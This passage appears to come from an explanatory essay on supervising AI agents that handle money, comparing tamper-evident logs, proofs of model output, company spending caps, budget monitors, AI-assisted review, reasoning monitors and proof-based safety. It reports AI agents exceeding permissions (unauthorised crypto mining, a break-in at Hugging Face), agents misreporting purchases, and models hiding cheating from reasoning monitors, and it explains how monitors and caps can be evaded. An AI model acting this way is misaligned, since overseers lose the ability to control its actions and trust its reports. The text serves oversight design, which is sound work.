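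When an agent acts off-chain, there may be no transaction for people to examine. Currency's *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026) describes an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission. Its developers found out from a security alarm on the company's cloud. The blockchain might have recorded coins arriving in an account, but not whose processors had mined them.

### Fingerprints of logs and models

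Developers can make off-chain records harder to falsify without publishing them. The firm could keep a log of its agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and store a digest, or fingerprint, of the log on a blockchain. Any change to the log would change its digest, so an auditor who later receives the log can recompute the digest and compare it with the one on the blockchain.

It is better to link the entries. If *e*ₙ is the latest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous digest, the software computes

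*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where H is the function that produces digests. In a log of 1,000 entries, changing entry 400 changes its digest and the 600 after it, so the last digest protects the whole log. The protection starts only when the software publishes a digest. If it does so at midnight, anyone who controls the log has all day to rewrite that day's entries.

A matching digest shows that the log existed at a certain time and has not changed since. It does not show that the log was true or complete, because a digest can be computed for any log, including one with false or missing entries. Separate software that the agent cannot alter should therefore write the log. The reasons recorded in the log still call for caution, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its action. Somebody also has to store the log, because nobody can reconstruct it from the digest.

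If OpenAI had published a digest of the Sepolia log on 26 June, an outside auditor could have confirmed in September that nobody had rewritten the log since. But the digest would not have prompted anyone to read the log earlier.

A digest of the file that holds a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) would similarly let a buyer detect that a seller had changed models, which an ERC-8004 identity does not reveal. However, the buyer needs the file to check the digest, and most companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights secret. The check also doesn't show that the model answering customers is the one in the file. The same model can behave very differently with other instructions or tools, so the digest should cover those as well.

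a16z crypto has a longer list of what users would need before they could trust an agent to act for them. They would need evidence of how its developers trained it, what instructions it has, what it has done, and whether its provider can change it after release. Digests help with the instructions and the record of actions. They can reveal a change by the provider if somebody checks, but can't prevent it.

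### Proof that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof can connect the stored model to a particular answer. Let *w* be the model's weights, *C* a published digest of them, *x* the input and *y* the output. The company that runs the model can prove that it knows some *w* for which

H(*w*) = *C* and *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*

where *f* is the computation that turns weights and an input into an output. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can do this without revealing *w*. A smart contract can check the proof much more cheaply than it could run the model, although producing the proof takes far more computing than simply running it. A cheaper method is to run the model in a secure enclave that signs its output, but then users have to trust the enclave's maker.

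The contract could release 300 USDC for a report only if it received a proof that the firm's approved AI judge had read that exact report and passed it. This would prevent a dishonest operator from substituting a cheaper model or inventing a verdict.

The proof would not show that the verdict was right. If the report contained hidden instructions and the judge followed them, the proof would still be valid. It also would not show that the figures in the report were true, or that the agent had done nothing else that day.

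It might not even show that the verdict was typical. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same report can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a poor report has a 5% chance of passing. An operator who runs the judge 60 times has a chance of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

of getting at least one pass, and can submit the proof for that run alone. To prevent this, the contract has to fix the source of randomness before the operator sees the result, and accept only one run. The instructions to the judge also have to be part of *x*, or the operator could add a sentence telling it to be generous.

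### Whether the records help anyone catch an agent

All these methods make evidence more reliable, but unreliable evidence may not be the main reason people fail to catch misbehaving agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents after an internal alert on 19 July, but conceded that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. People needed to act on those signals, and they did not need a blockchain to prove the signals were genuine.

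An experiment could separate the two problems. Researchers would give reviewers several weeks of records from purchasing agents, some of which had cheated in known ways, such as paying an accomplice or leaving a purchase out of their final report. One group would get an ordinary company log. A second would get the same log with its digests stored on a blockchain, plus the public list of payments. In half the cases, the agent or its operator would have tried to alter the log afterwards. The researchers would count how many cheats each group caught, how many honest agents it accused, and how long the work took.

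If the second group did better only where someone had altered the log, on-chain records would be worth having mainly when the firm distrusts whoever keeps its logs. If it also did better on the unaltered logs, the list of payments would be helping reviewers notice things they would otherwise miss. If neither group caught many cheats, the firm would do better to spend its money on alarms and more time for its reviewers.

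The test would need about 80 cheating agents in each group to distinguish reliably between a group that catches 60% of cheats and one that catches 80%. If only one agent in fifty cheated, each group would need more than 4,000 agents' records. Making half the agents cheat would save money, but reviewers who expected a cheat in every second file would probably do better than they would at work. Wolfe's baggage searchers missed far fewer targets when half the bags contained one.

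## How smart contracts compare with other ways of supervising AI

The closest alternative to the firm's wallet is to have a company enforce the same limit. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added Agent Controls to Coinbase for Agents, a service that connects an AI agent to a customer's Coinbase account. The customer can cap each trade and the total traded in 24 hours. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that she can also set a percentage loss at which the agent must stop trading until she turns trading back on.

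### Limits on a company's server

Coinbase checks every order on its own servers and refuses any that would exceed a cap. This is better than the firm's contract in two respects. First, the 24-hour cap is a true rolling window, which an ordinary database can keep easily, so there is no midnight loophole. Second, the caps are in dollars, whatever the agent trades, and Coinbase refuses any order it can't value. A contract would need an oracle to value orders in dollars. Lobstar Wilde's accident could not have happened here, because the agent can send money out of the account only in small payments for data.

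The limits have gaps, though. Caps apply only if the customer sets them, and closing a position or converting one currency into another doesn't count towards them. Each data payment is limited to 5 USDC, but a hundred payments could total 500 USDC. Coinbase says that other spending controls may apply, and warns that its servers don't enforce a budget given to the agent as an instruction.

In its launch post in June, Coinbase compared the service to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison fits best if the customer opens a separate portfolio for the agent and puts in only what she can afford to lose, because the balance itself then limits what the agent can spend.

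Circle's agent wallet holds its money on a blockchain, but Circle, rather than the blockchain, enforces the spending limits. It checks each request and rejects those that break a cap or an allowlist. Someone with an earlier approval to draw on the wallet can still use that approval outside Circle, where these checks don't apply. The private key is split into two shares, both needed for a signature, and Circle says it can't move funds without the owner's authorisation. To change a limit, the owner enters a code that Circle emails to her. This protects her only while the agent can't read that inbox, and Breckenridge and colleagues showed that agents readily use an approval method they can access.

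At launch, the payments company Stripe required a person to approve every purchase an agent made. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill describes how the agent requests a payment and explains what it is for. The customer must approve the request in an app before the agent receives a single-use card number. Stripe can tie the number to an amount, a currency and a merchant, so a thief could do little with it. But the agent writes the explanation that the customer reads. Approving every request would also be tiresome for a customer whose agent makes 200 purchases a day, and Stripe planned to let customers set limits within which their agents could act alone.

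| | Who can change the rule | Who can reverse a mistake | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's wallet contract | The holder of the owner's key, after 48 hours | Nobody, though Circle can freeze USDC | The code's author and whoever guards the keys |
| Coinbase for Agents | The logged-in account holder, or Coinbase | Nobody, for a settled data payment | Coinbase, with both the money and the rule |
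| Circle's agent wallet | Whoever can read the emailed code, or Circle | Nobody, once the payment is final | Circle, with the rule but not with sole control of the money |
| Stripe's one-time card | The customer, who decides each time | Often the bank that issued the card, after a dispute | Stripe and the bank |

The Paypers reports that changing Coinbase's settings requires the customer's password and a second login step, so an agent cannot change its own permissions. Coinbase itself could change how its checks work, and it leaves customers with the risk of whatever their agents do. Even so, a firm that only wants to cap its own agent's spending will usually do better with a limit enforced by a company, preferably on a card, because the firm may get its money back after a mistake. A smart contract is more attractive if the suppliers accept only stablecoins or the firm has reason to distrust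 the company.

### When a blockchain adds something

*Do you need a Blockchain?* (2018), by Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, sets out a widely used test for whether to use a blockchain. Its questions include whether the application needs to store anything, whether more than one party writes to the record, and whether there is an always-online third party that all the writers trust. A blockchain is appropriate when several writers distrust one another and have no such third party, as Visconti, Vitaletti and Zecchini summarise the result in *Do your readers need a blockchain?* (2024). *Do you need a blockchain in construction?* (2020) adapts the test for builders and adds the question of whether the participants *want* to use a third party, since some would give up speed to avoid one.

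The firm and its agent fail this test. They do need to store the day's total, and both the owner and the agent send orders. But a bank or Coinbase could keep the total, and so could the firm's own database if the agent couldn't alter it. *Understanding blockchain* (2022) says there is little point in a blockchain unless the participants' interests conflict. A misaligned agent's interests do conflict with the firm's, but the firm, unlike a company dealing with its rivals, can impose a rule without the other side's consent.

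Now suppose that three rival AI developers agree to submit a safety report before they start any large training run. A shared record accepts notice of a run only if a regulator has already signed the report. If all three developers trust the regulator, it can keep the record in a database, and a blockchain again fails the test. But if one developer is based abroad, it may suspect that the regulator would let a domestic company backdate its reports, and the other two may object to any operator in that developer's country. In that case, no single operator is acceptable to all three, so a blockchain could be useful.

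The order of entries also matters, because a report filed after the run has started is much less useful. *Review of Blockchain Technology and its Expectations* (2018) lists dependence on order among the conditions that suit a blockchain. The regulator can have a say in which reports are accepted without being able to invent one. *A Decision Framework for Blockchain Adoption* (2022) compares this role to that of a judge, who decides what evidence is admissible but can't produce any.

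Since everyone involved is known, they could use a permissioned blockchain, which only admitted computers can help run. If the regulator and each of the three developers had one computer, and a simple majority could approve entries, the developers could outvote the regulator on anything that suited them all. They could instead use seven computers, three for the developers and four for the regulator and independent bodies, and require five votes to approve an entry. The developers would then need at least two votes from the other group, which would need at least one vote from a developer.

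The reports should stay off the blockchain. Vuorinen (2018) summarises a flowchart from NIST, the US standards agency, that recommends using a blockchain only for data that is not sensitive and that nobody will need to change or delete. The developers could record digests of the reports instead, but these would not reveal a training run that a developer never reported.

Members of the public who wanted to check the record might also have to trust someone else's copy of it. Visconti and colleagues point out that Wüst and Gervais's test considers only the people who write to a blockchain. Anyone with a complete copy can read it without trusting anybody, but a full copy of Ethereum needs more than two terabytes of fast storage. A reader with a phone may have to ask several nodes and accept the majority's answer. If only one node can answer her question, she must rely on it as a trusted third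 party. Dylan Yaga, a co-author of NIST's guide to blockchains, told the agency that "you do need trust", though not in a third party such as a bank.

Delay and cost depend heavily on the blockchain. On Ethereum, a payment becomes final after roughly 13 minutes. If a wallet payment uses 100,000 units of gas at a billionth of an ether each, and ether costs $2,500, the fee is 25 cents. Two hundred payments a day would then cost $50, a tenth of the firm's daily cap. *Coinbase for Agents* (Maier, 2026) cites the x402 white paper's figures of about 200 milliseconds and almost no fee on Coinbase's network, Base. These figures come from the system's promoters, and a payment confirmed that quickly depends at first on Base, because Ethereum's validators have not yet finalised it. A company's server can also refuse an order in a fraction of a second, while waiting for a person may take hours.

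### Budgets in the software that runs the agent

Some of what an agent spends never passes through a wallet. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days before the team received a $47,000 bill for using the models. A wallet contract would not have helped, because the charges built up on an account and the invoice came afterwards.

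An Agent Contract is a set of limits enforced by the software that runs the agent, without a blockchain. The contract specifies what the agent receives and must deliver, which tools it may use, how much it may consume and how long it may take. It also defines success and the events that end the job early. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each step and halts the agent when any budget runs out, whether or not the agent cooperates.

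An agent that delegates work must share out its own budget. If *B* is the total and *b*ⱼ the amount given to agent *j*, then

Σ *b*ⱼ ≤ *B*

For the firm's ten agents, this would limit computing costs much as a shared cap on their wallets limits payments.

The wallet knows the size of a payment before it makes it, but the monitor learns what a call to a model has consumed only when the call ends. Ye and Tan therefore admit that their contracts can't prevent one expensive call from exceeding the budget, only the calls after it. If a single call can use at most *m*, total consumption can reach almost *B* + *m*. An operator who knew *m* could refuse to start a call unless

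*c* + *m* ≤ *B*

where *c* is consumption so far. This would keep the agent within its budget, but some jobs would stop early because the next call *might* have been too expensive.

The experiments included an overrun of this kind. Ye and Tan ran 50 trials with a team of three agents, and the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens (pieces of text, the unit in which model companies usually charge) had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

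In another experiment, agents under contract used 90% fewer of these text tokens on 70 programming problems than agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems, while the agents without a contract solved 60.0%. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents under contract also got at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget may not account for all the savings.

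The monitor is cheap and also covers activity that doesn't go through a wallet, such as web searches. But it runs on the operator's own computers, so an administrator can change the budget without anyone outside knowing. An agent that broke out of its environment, as OpenAI's did in July, might be able to do the same.

### A second model to help the reviewer

None of these limits can detect a worthless dataset. A manager could if she had time, and a second AI model can save her time by reviewing every purchase and sending her the suspicious ones. Unlike the AI judge in Tomašev and colleagues' market, this model only advises the manager, who makes the decision.

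Suppose the firm's agent makes 200 payments a day, one in a thousand payments is bad, and the model flags 90% of the bad payments and 2% of the good ones. The manager gets about four flags a day and can spend ten minutes on each. But she will see about 22 false alarms for every real problem, so she may still get into the habit of approving everything.

OpenAI tested this kind of help in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for faults in code written by other models. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own model, and the bugs were either ordinary mistakes or inserted by people. A cheating agent would try to write something that both the model and the manager would accept.

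If the manager reviews payments before they are made, she can prevent a loss, but the agent works more slowly. Reviewing them afterward avoids the delay but can only help her prevent later losses.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor (usually another model) can read it. Unlike the other methods, this can reveal that an agent intends to cheat before it has done anything. In experiments that OpenAI published in March 2025, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of a set of cheats on programming tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

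The researchers then trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. So a developer who uses the monitor to correct the model may leave the monitor unable to detect cheating.

Models can also leave things out of their reasoning without such training. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring its models' reasoning had become harder. A monitor that worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on newer ones.

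Reading a model's reasoning is much more useful for detecting misconduct than for ruling it out. In the Sepolia incident, an alert monitor reading the log could have stopped the model before it spent somebody else's funds. The firm may also be unable to run such a monitor itself, because companies that sell access to their models often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

### Proving safety in advance

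The most ambitious alternative is to prove that an AI system will behave safely before anyone lets it act. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had suggested using smart contracts for AI safety nine years earlier, argued that this was the only path to guaranteed control of AGI. Their argument relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even if it is very hard to find. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof that the program meets people's requirements. A short, simple checker would then accept or reject the proof, no matter how clever the AI was. Nazarov hoped signatures would provide the same kind of protection, but a proof could cover far more than payments.

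*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task of guaranteeing an AI's safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that holds as long as the world model is accurate.

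The world model for the firm's spending cap is little more than a running total, so the contract's code is comparatively easy to verify. A rule against buying worthless datasets would require someone to model how each dataset affects the firm's forecasts and then define "worthless". A rule against harming people would require a model of people. Supporters reply that the model needn't be perfect, since it can include uncertainty and make the AI cautious where that uncertainty is high. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for a system as complicated as a city or a human body, and they expect that a proof about a bad model would give false confidence.

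Progress since then has been mostly on the proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a language that a computer can check. This makes the verifier look more feasible, but mathematics problems come with a complete specification and don't need a model of the outside world. No one appears to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent that deals with people and companies.

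### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides a legal standard for comparing these methods. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

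The firm's wallet alone would not satisfy Article 14. Pausing payments usually leaves a purchasing agent in a safe state, but the wallet can't switch off the agent, show why the agent made a payment, or reverse one. Paying by card would make payments easier to reverse, and AI-assisted review or a log of the agent's reasoning would help the firm interpret them. To comply, the firm would need to combine several of these methods and add a way to switch off the agent.

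The article probably doesn't apply to the firm's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that AI agents don't automatically count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Where those duties apply, the supplier must design the system for oversight, but the Act doesn't clearly require the business using it to put those measures into practice. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that stop buttons suit agents, because an automatic stop works only if someone foresaw what should trigger it, and some actions leave no safe state to return to.

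The methods differ most in what they can inspect and when they can act.

| Method | What it inspects | Does it act before the deed? | Who can change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Amounts, recipients, signatures and reports from oracles | Yes, if the action needs its permission | Whoever holds the owner's key or the upgrade key | The agent acts outside it, the code is faulty or a report is false |
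| Limit enforced by a company | Orders sent through that company | Yes | The account holder and the company | The agent gets hold of the owner's login, or the money moves by another route |
| Agent Contract | Computing, time and use of tools | Before the next step, but not during a call to the model | Whoever runs the agent's software | One call exceeds the budget, or the agent gets control of the monitor |
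| Human review helped by AI | Anything the reviewers can see, including quality | Only if the action waits for approval | The reviewers' employer and the model's maker | The model misses the problem, or the reviewer approves out of habit |
| Monitoring of reasoning | What the model writes before it acts | Only if the agent waits for the monitor | Usually the model's developer | The model leaves its real reasons out |
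| Proof-based safety | A program or plan, checked against a model of the world | Yes | Whoever writes the specification and the world model | The specification or the world model is wrong |
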